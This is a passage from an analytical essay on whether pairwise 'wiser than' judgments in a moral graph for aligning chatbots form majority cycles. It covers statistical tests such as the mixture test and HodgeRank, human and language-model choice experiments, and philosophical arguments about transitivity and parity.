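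With up to five values, shares that satisfy every triangle inequality always fit some mixture of rankings. The four-value table satisfies them all, since 100 people with consistent rankings can produce it. With six or more values, the inequalities are necessary but not sufficient. Wasson and colleagues instead listed all 5,040 rankings of seven values and used linear programming to look for weights on them that reproduced the shares. Ten values would require listing more than 3.6 million rankings.

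A table can therefore pass the mixture test and still contain a majority cycle. It can also fail the test without containing one. If everyone judges X wiser than Y and Y wiser than Z, but only half judge X wiser than Z, the majorities fit the order XYZ even though no mixture of consistent rankings fits the shares.

Passing the mixture test is weak evidence of consistency, since three shares picked at random between 0 and 100% pass two times out of three. They pass the fixed-order test three times out of four and the 90% version less than 1% of the time. Failing isn't conclusive either, because sampling error can push shares over the limit. With only 15 choices per pair, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used QTEST, a program for testing models of choice, to further examine the sets of choices that broke the inequality. A moral graph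 may also fail because different people judged different pairs.

Pooling two groups that each have a clear order can create a cycle. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, half of a sample judges X wiser than Y by 90 to 10, Y wiser than Z by 60 to 40, and X wiser than Z by 90 to 10, which gives the order XYZ. In the other half, Y beats X by 80 to 20, Y beats Z by 90 to 10, and everyone judges Z wiser than X, which gives YZX. When the halves are pooled, X beats Y with 55%, Y beats Z with 75%, and Z beats X with 55%.

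Pooling can also hide disorder. Wasson and colleagues tested five language models, and the averaged answers from four of them fitted a mixture, though most of the separate sets of answers from those models did not. A developer should therefore look at plausible subgroups separately. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) provides a way to test whether two groups' pairwise judgments differ without assuming that either group's judgments follow an order.

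### Separating scores from loops

The tests so far give little idea of where in a table the cycles lie. Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed a method for locating them, now known as HodgeRank, in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). It gives each value a score, chosen so that the differences between scores fit the majority margins with the smallest sum of squared errors. The cyclic remainder is what is left of the margins after subtracting those differences.

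When every pair has the same number of judgments, a value's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of values. A beats B by 0.20, loses to C by 0.10 and beats D by 0.10, so its score is 0.20/4 = 0.05. B scores 0.25, C scores −0.025 and D scores −0.275. The resulting order, B, A, C, D, matches the ranking by Borda score, which is the average share of judgments a value wins.

| Pair | Actual margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
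|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| B over C | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| C over A | 0.10 | −0.075 | 0.175 |
| A over D | 0.10 | 0.325 | −0.225 |
| B over D | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.275 |
| C over D | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The squared margins add up to 0.90 and the squared remainders to 0.335, so the remainders account for about 37% of the total. Using log-odds instead of margins, as the Bradley-Terry model does, also gives 37%.

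The baseline for this percentage depends on the number of values. If the judgments were pure noise, the remainder would contain on average (K − 2)/K of the squared margins for K values, which is half for four values and 98% for 85. A better check is to simulate judgments from the fitted scores and measure the remainder. In the example, with 100 judgments per pair, sampling error would produce a remainder of about 0.03, so most of the 0.335 is real.

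The cycle may still be due to chance. If A had beaten C by 55 to 45, there would be no cycle, but the remainder would fall only from 37% to 32%. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, explain that a table can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. Suppose the scores alone put A ahead of B by 10 points, B ahead of C by 10, and A ahead of C by 20. A cyclic part of strength x adds x points to each of the first two margins and subtracts x from the third. The majorities form a cycle only if x is more than 20.

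The sum of the margins around a triangle, which Jiang and colleagues call its curl, shows where the remainder comes from. For A, B and C the curl is 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.70. For A, B and D it is larger, 0.20 + 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.90, even though the majorities there don't form a cycle. This curl is large because A beats D by only 0.10, although A beats B by 0.20 and B beats D by 0.80.

To see which pairs this affects, Jiang and colleagues divide a triangle's curl by three times the score difference between two of its values. If the absolute value of the result is above 1, the loop outweighs the scores for that pair. In their ranking of six films from Netflix ratings, this happened only for *Witness* and *October Sky*, and different ranking methods ordered those two differently. In the four-value table, it happens for A and B and for A and C, so the scores are a poor guide to where A belongs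 but a better guide to the order of B, C and D.

When some pairs haven't been compared, the remainder splits further into local loops, which show up in triangles of compared items, and long loops that triangles don't reveal. If the loops are mostly local, Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking is reliable on a coarse scale. For example, gourmets' comparisons might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all gourmets prefer the second group to the first. Long loops put the coarse ranking in doubt as well.

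Suppose nobody had compared A with C or B with D. The remaining majorities fit the order A, B, C, D, and no complete triangles remain to check. But the margins round the square add up to 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70, and the remainder is 49% of the total. All of it is in the long loop, a part that is always zero when every pair has been compared. Comparing A with C would divide the square into two triangles. With the table's figures, A, B and C have a curl of 0.70, and A, C and D have a curl of zero, so with that single comparison we could trace the whole problem to A, B and C.

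The size of the remainder doesn't by itself show whether a table is intransitive. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) made a similar objection to a numerical index of intransitivity that wasn't based on a model of choice. They reclassified that study's participants using the fixed-order and mixture models.

### What to do next

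If one majority in a cycle is unclear, the developer should collect the next judgments on that pair. Bringing the total for C and A up to 780 judgments takes 680 more, while doing the same for all six pairs would take 4,080. If C and A are still too close to call, the developer can treat them as tied, and then no other value beats A.

If all three majorities are clear, the next step is to have the same people judge all three pairs and check the shares against the triangle inequality. If the shares violate it by more than sampling error, some people are giving circular answers, and the developer should review the wording and context and ask those people to explain their answers. If the shares satisfy it, they are compatible with people who each judge consistently but disagree with one another. The developer can then split the sample by subgroup or by a more specific context and check whether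 the judgments within each group form an order. If the cycle remains, more data won't remove it, and the developer needs an aggregation rule that can handle cycles.

If the remainder is large but there is no cycle, the developer can still follow the majorities, but should use the scores with care and check any pair that the scores order differently from the majority. If the remainder is mostly in long loops, the best pair to compare next is one that hasn't been compared and that cuts across a loop.

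## How often human comparisons form cycles

Resampling the votes in the four-value example gives a cycle among A, B and C about 83% of the time. How much a developer should trust that figure depends on how common cycles are in general. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which one person chooses between the same options many times. That evidence applies only indirectly to a moral graph, because majority votes can form a cycle even if every voter is consistent, and can form an order when voters' own views are circular.

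### Choices between gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce cycles in one person's choices. He offered people five gambles, a to e. Gamble a gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and gamble e gave an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step from a to e cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. Participants saw the chance only as a shaded sector on a disc, so they could easily overlook a difference of 1 in 24. Tversky expected some of them to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing a with e. The kidney participant who looked at dependents only when the years of life were close followed the same kind of rule.

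Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. For six of them, the usual choices formed a cycle. The first participant took a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet took e over a 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their choices had satisfied it.

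In a second experiment, students chose between fictional college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky screened 36 students and kept 15. Their usual choices were circular in 30.7% of groups of three applicants. Tversky would have expected 19.9% if each student had a consistent order and sometimes departed from it. Random choices would have given 25%.

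Tversky selected both the options and the participants to make cycles likely, so these figures are not estimates of how often people's choices form cycles. He said the question was whether reliable cycles could occur at all. Small changes to the gambles made cycles less common. Among 36 new students, 13 showed the circular pattern with the original gambles, 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and 8 did when the prizes were closer together.

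Tversky's test found five of the six cycles statistically significant, but it used the wrong distribution. When Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985, only one remained significant (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011, *Transitivity of Preferences*). The correction got little attention. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

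They also make the more basic objection that a person's choices can form a cycle even if the person never has a circular preference. In their example, an adviser always meets a student at whichever place is closest to that day's classroom. Because the classroom changes, the adviser's choices over a week form the same cycle as those of Maya, Omar and Tess.

A fairer test is whether the percentages around a cycle total more than 200%, the maximum for consistent rankings. Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, for a total of 215%. But with 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that total is about 17 points, so the excess could easily be due to chance.

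Regenwetter and colleagues applied this kind of test to 107 data sets that pooled choices from many people. Several of the original studies had tried to produce cycles. Only 12 data sets broke the limits, and four did so significantly, which is about what chance alone would produce at the 5% level. The researchers put little weight on this result because some of the studies let participants go back and change earlier answers. The result also doesn't mean that majority cycles were rare, since a table can contain a cycle and still pass the test, as the four-value one does.

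Later experiments have found better evidence of circular preferences, mostly with options chosen to produce them. Suppose one lottery pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, a second pays $1, $6 or $8, and a third pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore have circular preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice. Birnbaum (2021) gave 22 people choices of the same design, repeating each choice 60 times, and found significant signs of circular preferences in seven people, at least part of the time.

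Other designs give much lower rates. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* found that one person out of 136 violated transitivity in two related sets of choices in a way that one rule like Tversky's could explain. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choices to separate real preferences from noise, and concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations in two existing datasets were genuine.

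So some people do have circular preferences, but the rate depends so heavily on the options that no single figure would transfer to values. The rate also depends on how the options are presented. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments in which people were transitive much more often when the display helped them weigh each option as a whole. Moral Graph Elicitation may instead lead participants to compare the two cards item by item, because GPT-4 bases its stories on that kind of comparison. A developer could test this by showing some participants each card separately before asking the question.

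### Moral judgments by people and by models

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues studied moral choices, which are closer to value judgments than money gambles are. They asked 28 people to compare violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for others' physical well-being. Each person's choices were compatible both with a single order from which they sometimes departed and with a mixture of several orders. The single-order model did badly when the researchers allowed only a low rate of departures. Overall, the mixture model explained the data best, which suggests that people were moving between different consistent orders. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) also finds coherence in the compromises people make between conflicting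 moral values.

This is the closest individual evidence to the "wiser than" question, and it favours transitivity, but the sample is small. Even if 10% of the population had circular moral preferences, a random sample of 28 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The task also differed from that question, because participants judged which act was morally worse rather than whether one value made another unnecessary.

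Wasson and colleagues adapted the design for language models. They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Each of six sets contained one violation of each principle, and severity fell from set to set. Five models judged all 21 pairs in every set, once in each order, which gave 60 sets of choices.

The model's choices fitted a single order in 36 of the 60 sets and contained at least one cycle in the other 24. Only eight sets fitted an order with at least 90% certainty on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of orders fitted 13 sets. Swapping which violation came first changed the model's ranking, or the cycles in it, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second mildest. Wasson and colleagues had to read the models'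 choices from the first word of the answer, so they ran all five models without reasoning beforehand. Models that reason first may be more consistent.

### How averaging can create an order

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, the disorder mostly disappeared. Four models' averaged answers fitted a mixture, and all four now fitted a single order too. These four models and most of the 28 human participants ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the mildest. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 sets it came from. None of Gemini's separate sets fitted a mixture, but its average did.

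For example, suppose two sets of judgments about values X, Y and Z each contain a strong cycle, but the cycles run in opposite directions.

| Judgment | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Y over Z | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Z over X | 80% | 10% | 45% |

The first set adds up to 240%. In the second, the majorities for Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z add up to 220%. Both totals are above the ceiling for consistent rankings, so neither set could come from people who all rank consistently. But when the two sets are averaged, the majorities put X first, Y second and Z third, and the shares fit a mixture of consistent rankings.

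If two sets of shares each come from some mixture of rankings, their average comes from the two mixtures combined. So if every set passes the mixture test, the average will too, and averaging can also turn a failure into a pass. When the test is for a single order, averaging can turn a failure into a pass or a pass into a failure, since pooling two groups that each have a clear order can create a cycle.

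People can't report the probability that they will make a given choice, so researchers have to estimate it from repeated choices. Wasson and colleagues cite the study of 28 people as an example of research that aggregates responses. Its result of 28 out of 28 should therefore be compared with the averaged result for the models, four out of five. The 36 out of 60 comes from a stricter test that the people didn't take.

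A moral graph averages over much more than this, including different people, different ideas of the context and different days. An orderly graph is therefore weak evidence that any participant holds that order. To find out whether participants do, a developer would need some of them to judge all three pairs in a triangle, and the 2023 trial didn't select stories for this purpose.

### Comparisons of chatbot answers

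Developers already hold millions of human comparisons of chatbot answers, but many of these datasets can't reveal cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. Most of the comparisons come from a dataset of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, which counts one answer as preferred to another if it appeared later but still has a higher score. If answer A has a higher score than B, and B than C, then C can't have a higher score than A, so these comparisons can't form a cycle even if the readers' preferences did. Other datasets compare only two answers to a question, and a cycle needs at least three.

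Jahan and colleagues measured cycles for three language models acting as judges. GPT-4o broke transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. The researchers treat a triple as testable only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B wins both or loses both, the third choice can't complete a cycle. If the rates count only testable triples, random choices would form cycles in 50% of them, compared with 25% of all triples. In that case, and if the answers came in no particular order, the three models' rates correspond to about 2%, 4% and 6% of all triples.

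A model can form few cycles and still judge badly. For example, one that always preferred the longer answer would form none. GPT-4o had the lowest cycle rate, but it agreed with the human choice only 69% of the time, and it picked the longer answer in 248 of its 419 disagreements.

Irrelevant features can easily sway a model that compares two texts side by side. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Models judging the pair side by side reversed their choice in about 35% of cases, but when they scored each answer separately, the result changed in only 9%. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave the answers identical scores at least 84% of the time when scoring them separately. Such a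 model, if used to compare values that serve different goods, would probably pick a winner on style where a person would say "neither".

Newer models may well produce fewer cycles. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them carry out whichever they chose. Three randomly chosen tasks were less likely to form a cycle when the model was more capable. These were preferences about the models' own work, so they are weak evidence about human values. But they suggest that a synthetic moral graph could have fewer cycles just because its developer switched to a better model, even if people's views stayed the same.

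### Why more values mean more cycles

In theory, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of values grows. This is easiest to prove if everyone ranks the values at random. With many people and three values, the majorities then form a cycle about 8.8% of the time. The moral graph has 85 values, and 84 of them can be divided into 28 triples with no values in common. Random rankings make these triples independent, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle is 0.912 to the power of 28, or about 8%, which leaves at least a 92% chance of a cycle somewhere. With 300 values, the chance of avoiding a cycle is at most about 1 in 10,000.

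The number of people has little effect on how often cycles form. If three people rank three values at random, their combined rankings form a cycle 5.6% of the time, and adding more people never raises this above 8.8%.

But the assumption is extreme, because it means people share no opinions at all. Suppose 10% of a very large population share one ranking and the other 90% rank at random. The random rankings cancel out, so on every pair 55% favour the value that the shared ranking puts higher, and no cycle forms however many values there are. Modest agreement is therefore enough to prevent the cycles that the theory predicts. A developer would still see cycles in a small sample. With 100 judgments per pair, chance would reverse about 13% of those 55% majorities, and some of those reversals would create cycles.

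A cycle in the graph may not matter much. If all the values in it lose to the same wiser value, the developer can still pick that value. The number of cycles is also a poor measure of disorder. Regenwetter and colleagues take 102 items, numbered 0 to 101, with every higher number preferred to every lower one, and then reverse a single pair. Making item 0 beat item 2 creates one three-item cycle, while making it beat item 101 instead creates 100 of them.

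### The single cycle in the 2023 moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle, but their graph had only 100 arrows, so few others could have formed. If people had ranked the 85 values at random and the developer had compared every pair, about 8,700 of the 98,770 triples would have been cyclic.

A cycle needs a loop of arrows. If the graph has k separate parts, it takes 85 − k arrows to connect the values within each part without making a loop. Each further arrow adds one independent loop, so the graph has 100 − (85 − k), or 15 + k, of them. That would be 16 loops if the graph has one part and 25 if it has ten. If the team had compared every pair of values, there would have been 3,486.

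A loop is a cycle only if all its arrows point the same way round. If the arrows pointed in random directions, a triangle would be a cycle one time in four and a square one time in eight. A random graph with 16 separate triangles would contain at most one cycle about 6% of the time, and one with 16 separate squares about 39% of the time. So unless most of the loops were triangles, the team could easily have found just one cycle even if the arrows had been random.

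One of the 16 loops formed a cycle, which is about 6%, but treating the loops as independent trials gives a 95% interval from 0.2% to 30%. Even this interval overstates the evidence, because a loop tests transitivity only if all its arrows belong to the same context, and the 100 arrows covered several contexts. If GPT-4 wrote most of its stories in one direction, cycles were even less likely to appear. The single cycle is compatible with either an orderly or a very disorderly set of values.

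The 89% of participants who thought their value had a fair position were judging only the arrows next to it, so their answers don't rule out cycles. In the four-value example, C beats A, A beats B, and B beats C. Someone who holds any one of these three values would see one value that beats it and one that it beats, and could call its position fair.

The winning values in the moral graph depend on longer chains, because PageRank passes support along many arrows. A better check would show people their own value beside a value two arrows above it and ask directly which is wiser. If most people judged the higher value wiser, transitivity would hold for that chain. If most judged their own value wiser, the three values would form a cycle. If most answered "neither", the chain would give no reason to rank one above the other. Testing 100 such pairs with 15 judgments each would take 1,500 votes,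 as many as the whole 2023 trial could have collected.

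## Whether "wiser than" can be cyclical, and what to do when it is

Suppose a developer collects several thousand more judgments on A, B and C, and all three majorities hold up. If "wiser than" can't be cyclical, there is a mistake somewhere, and the developer should look for it before applying any rule. If it can, breaking the cycle may discard something that people got right.

Maya, Omar and Tess produced a cycle although each was consistent. The harder question is whether one careful person could be right to judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C and C wiser than A, all in the same context. Philosophers have debated this about "better than" since the 1980s, and some of their arguments also apply to "wiser than".

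### Arguments that "better than" must be transitive

Temkin reports in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* (2014) that the philosopher John Broome believes "better than" is transitive because of what the words mean. Being better is having more goodness, much as being taller is having more height. If A has more of something than B, and B has more than C, then A has more than C. On this view, anyone whose judgments form a cycle has made a mistake. The same would be true of "wiser" if it means "having more wisdom".

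Another argument is that circular preferences can lose people money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with someone who has A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This person would trade A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small fee to trade B for A, which leaves them where they started but poorer. In the four-value example, a developer who retrained a model whenever a majority favoured another value would likewise pay for three rounds of training to go from A to C to B and back to A.

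Looking ahead can prevent the loss. A developer who reaches B will go on to A, even for a fee, so moving from C to B means ending up with A minus the fee. The developer prefers C to that, so would stay at C. A developer who starts with A and knows this will move to C and stop. By the same reasoning, one who starts with B stops at A, and one who starts with C stops at B. Looking ahead therefore saves the money, but the value the model ends up with depends on the starting value.

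Foresight doesn't always protect against money pumps, either. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes one that works against people who look ahead, provided the exploiter is persistent. That pump assumes people would keep trusting their own rationality even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find this assumption implausible and offer a pump that doesn't rely on it. Another defence is to make a plan and stick to it, for instance by fixing the model's values for a year.

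The money pump gives a developer good reason not to follow every new majority. But it is weak evidence that any of the three judgments is false, since three people who are each consistent can lose money the same way if they keep outvoting one another.

### Spectrum cases

The strongest challenge to transitivity comes from Stuart Rachels, who devised the first argument of this kind in 1993, and Temkin, who has developed many others. Temkin has asked thousands of people whether they would prefer a pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two to five times as long, and he estimates that over 95% choose the shorter pain. When he asks whether two years of torture would be better than one extra mosquito bite a month throughout a very long life, over 95% choose the bites.

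*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel, 2018) gives a version by Rachels that connects the two answers. Life 1 contains one year of excruciating agony, life 2 contains two years of slightly milder pain, life 3 contains four years of still milder pain, and so on. Life 26 contains about 33.6 million years of something like a hangnail.

Suppose the agony has an intensity of 100 and each life's pain is 80% as intense as the pain in the life before. Multiplying intensity by years gives 100 for life 1, 160 for life 2, 256 for life 3 and about 12.7 million for life 26. By this measure, each life is worse than the one before it. But people who compare life 1 with life 26 look only at the intensities, 100 and 0.4, and choose the hangnail. So life 1 is better than life 2, life 2 is better than life 3, and so on down to life 26, which is better than life 1.

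Temkin's explanation is that different factors matter for different pairs. Total pain matters when two lives are close together on the spectrum, but when they are far apart, it matters whether the pain is bad enough to ruin a life. Broome would be right if each life had a fixed amount of goodness that depended only on what was in it. Temkin doubts that goodness always works like this, and argues that the meaning of a word can't settle whether it does.

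Temkin used to conclude that "better than" isn't transitive, but now makes the weaker claim that three attractive beliefs conflict and we must give up at least one. The beliefs are that "better than" is transitive, that a much longer pain is worse than a slightly more intense one, and that severe pain is worse than trivial pain of any length. Some utilitarians give up the third and accept that enough years of hangnail are worse than a year of agony.

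*Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses a different objection from Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve, who compare the argument to the paradox in which Achilles never catches the tortoise. If each reduction in pain is smaller than the last, the series may never reach a mild pain. The version with 26 lives avoids this problem because it has a definite end.

Nebel's own reply is harder to answer. Nebel adds three years of ecstasy to every life and supposes this is just enough to make life 1 neutral overall. Life 4, with eight years of severe pain, is still bad. Each later life seems worse than the one before, and anything worse than a bad life is bad, so life 26 must be bad. But life 1 seems worse than life 26, so it must be bad too, which contradicts the supposition that it is neutral. The argument does not assume transitivity. Nebel concludes that at least one of the comparisons is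 mistaken, and tentatively blames vagueness, as when one extra dollar never seems to make a poor person rich but enough extra dollars do.

Nebel's argument suggests a way to check cycles of values. If a value is acceptable to act on, any wiser value should be acceptable too. A person who finds A acceptable but C unacceptable should therefore reconsider their judgment that C is wiser than A. The developer has to ask the same people which values are acceptable and which are wiser, because different majorities could give inconsistent answers even if no individual did.

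### When neither value is wiser

Some comparisons may have no winner. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, considers a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, where neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make accounting the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. Chang concludes that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal, and calls such things "on a par".

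Chang also has to show that such things are comparable at all. Her argument starts with a pair that people can easily compare and changes one side in small steps, none of which seems enough to make the two incomparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable", just as removing one grain at a time never seems to destroy a heap. A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because neither value makes the other unnecessary whether they are on a par or can't be compared.

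Values that are on a par can seem to form a cycle when people have to pick one as wiser. Suppose a user shares the draft of a first novel with a chatbot. "Frank" means attending to the flaws an editor would notice, and "gentle" means attending to what would keep the user writing. "Gentle and truthful" adds attention to whether any praise is deserved. Everyone judges "gentle and truthful" wiser than "gentle", but "frank" is on a par with both.

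If people settle hard choices by picking the value with the shorter card, and "gentle" has the shortest card, "frank" the next and "gentle and truthful" the longest, they will choose "gentle" over "frank" and "frank" over "gentle and truthful". Together with the judgment that "gentle and truthful" is wiser than "gentle", these choices form a cycle. Coin flips on the two hard pairs would also produce a cycle one time in four, but more votes would show that the margins were close to zero. With a shared bias towards short cards, more votes would only make the cycle look more certain.

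### Whether gains in wisdom can lead back to the start

Klingefjord and colleagues base part of their definition of "wiser" on Charles Taylor's account of how people improve their views. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor argues that we can sometimes see that a change of view is a gain without any neutral standard for scoring the old and new views. The change itself may clear up a confusion, remove a contradiction or bring in something the person had overlooked.

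Taylor gives the example of Pete, who screams at his parents and feels cheated. Pete comes to see that he has been assuming, without quite realising it, that the eldest child deserves more. He would never have agreed with this as a principle, and he drops it. Knowing how the change came about makes him confident that he has grown.

Changes like this go in one direction, since there is no convincing story in which Pete gains insight by returning to his confusion. This seems to rule out cycles. If moving from B to A removes an error, someone who then goes to C and back to B has returned to the error, so one of those later steps was not a gain.

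But this conclusion requires each step to preserve the corrections made by earlier ones, and Taylor's argument doesn't guarantee that. He compares two views at a time and says that nothing need follow for people who hold a third. A step could fix one oversight and introduce another, and three such steps could lead back to the start. Levy, in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, also objects that the evidence from such changes is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. People may describe a change as growth whichever way they moved, so a developer should ask them what error the change removed.

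The definition used for the moral graph also leaves room for cycles. Broome's argument doesn't directly apply to it, because saying that a person with X no longer needs Y doesn't mean that X has more of some quantity. If "no longer needs Y" means that X serves every concern at least as well as Y and some concern better, no cycle can form. But Klingefjord and colleagues also count X as wiser if it balances Y "adequately" with other values, which seems to allow X to serve some concerns slightly worse than Y does.

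Suppose someone scores three values by how well they serve three concerns in one context.

| Value | Comfort | Honesty | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 70 |

This person thinks that one value makes another unnecessary if it is at least 20 points better on one concern and no more than 10 points worse on any other. By this rule, A makes B unnecessary because A does much more for independence and only slightly less for comfort and honesty. B makes C unnecessary because of its advantage on honesty, and C makes A unnecessary because of its advantage on comfort. The person applied one rule to fixed scores and got a cycle. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, points out more generally that transitivity can fail even if values never change with context, as long as they have several dimensions that don't simply add up. If this person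 added up the scores, the three values would tie at 210.

The question in the 2023 trial, whether the person in a story became wiser, can also produce a cycle. Someone who goes from B to A, then to C and back to B may be wiser after every step because they remember what they learned. Each "yes" would be correct, but the graph records only the values, so its arrows would form a cycle.

A well-supported cycle can therefore be either an error or a correct record of what people think. The developer can find out which by asking the people who judged each pair why they no longer needed the losing value, and then choose a response that fits their reasons.

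### Splitting the context

If people cite different circumstances in their reasons, the context is probably too broad. Suppose a chatbot is advising someone who wants to quit their job. Under value A, the chatbot attends to what would keep the household secure, under B to what the person would later regret, and under C to which work gives them energy. Half of the 100 participants picture a sole earner with no savings, and the other half someone with a year's savings.

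| Judgment | No savings | A year's savings | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 42 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| B over C | 32 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| C over A | 13 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 55 of 100 |

The last column shows the cycle from the four-value example, but each half of the sample has a clear order: A, B, C for the person without savings and B, C, A for the person with savings. Splitting the context is justified if new participants who read the more specific situations produce the same two orders. The chatbot also has to be able to tell which situation applies, perhaps by asking.

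A developer can abuse this method by splitting contexts until no disagreement is left. For example, ten yes-or-no details about the user make 1,024 contexts, and with one participant in each, a cycle could appear only if that person's own judgments were circular. A developer could also search for a split that ranks a favoured value first in the most common situations. Writing down the split and the reason for it before looking at the votes would make both abuses harder.

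*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) suggests splitting a value instead when people understand it differently. Supporters and opponents of gun control both care about security, so the developer could replace that value with "public security" and "personal security". This makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't settle it, since each side would put its own kind of security first.

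### Looking for a balancing value

People's reasons may instead show that each value leaves out something the others protect. Klingefjord and colleagues would then look for a new value that specifies, for example, when to put honesty before tact. With such a value, E, the person quitting a job might first consider what the household can't do without and then, within those limits, weigh regret and energy. If majorities judge E wiser than each of A, B and C, the cycle among those three remains, but the developer can choose E.

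A majority isn't enough to show that E balances the others, though. People who held A should also say they no longer need A once they have E, and likewise for B and C. Otherwise, E may have won only because its supporters outnumber everyone else.

The 2023 trial provides little evidence of this kind. In the part of the graph about religion, the winner was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which has the chatbot consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and their own conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues write in an appendix that 89% of people with a less wise value endorsed the winner over their own. But the survey result they cite is that 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair, and people can think that while still needing the value they started with.

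The easiest way to fake a balancing value is to make it vague, since everyone can support "be fair to all involved" if they each read their own view into it. The developer can test for this by showing two chatbot replies to people who hold A, B and C and asking which reply follows the new value better. If they split the same way as before, the new value has only hidden their disagreement. A language model can also keep writing new candidates until one happens to win, so the developer needs to test the final candidate on people who haven't seen the earlier ones.

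### Recording parity

If most people choose "neither", and still do after a small improvement to one of the values, the two are probably on a par. In the novel example, people would say "neither" when comparing "frank" with "gentle", and again when comparing "frank" with "gentle and truthful". The developer can record this in the graph and let the model use either value or ask the user which kind of feedback they want.

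Recording one pair as on a par removes a three-value cycle but doesn't make the judgments consistent. If A is wiser than B and B is wiser than C, transitivity requires A to be wiser than C, so A and C can't be on a par. At least two of the three pairs have to be on a par. In the four-value example, B could keep its 70 to 30 lead over C while the other two pairs in the cycle are recorded as on a par, if people's answers support that.

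When two values are on a par, the developer can choose between them, so a company that dislikes a winning value may be tempted to declare it on a par with a more convenient one and train the model on that instead. The company should therefore decide, before seeing the results, what share of "neither" answers counts as parity.

### Recognising a conflict of interests

Some cycles may arise because whatever one group gains, another loses. Suppose a chatbot is advising a district on how to share a river during a drought. Value A means attending to crops that would fail, B to homes that would run dry, and C to fish that would die. Farmers rank the values A, B, C, townspeople rank them B, C, A, and people who fish for a living rank them C, A, B. If the groups are equal in size, majorities rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which forms a cycle.

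More detail about the drought won't help, because everyone already has the same situation in mind. The developer can check whether interests are causing the cycle by asking people how they would judge if the district paid them for their losses, or if they belonged to another group. If the farmers would accept B if they were paid for their crops, they were probably defending their income rather than judging wisdom.

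The fallbacks that Klingefjord and colleagues suggest are little help here. Using separate models wouldn't settle how to divide a single river, and a majority vote on each pair of values would reproduce the cycle. The groups could negotiate over water and money together, which gives them more to trade than a choice among three values. If the chatbot needs an answer before they agree, the developer has to use an aggregation rule that can handle cycles, and should present the result as a compromise rather than as the wisest value.

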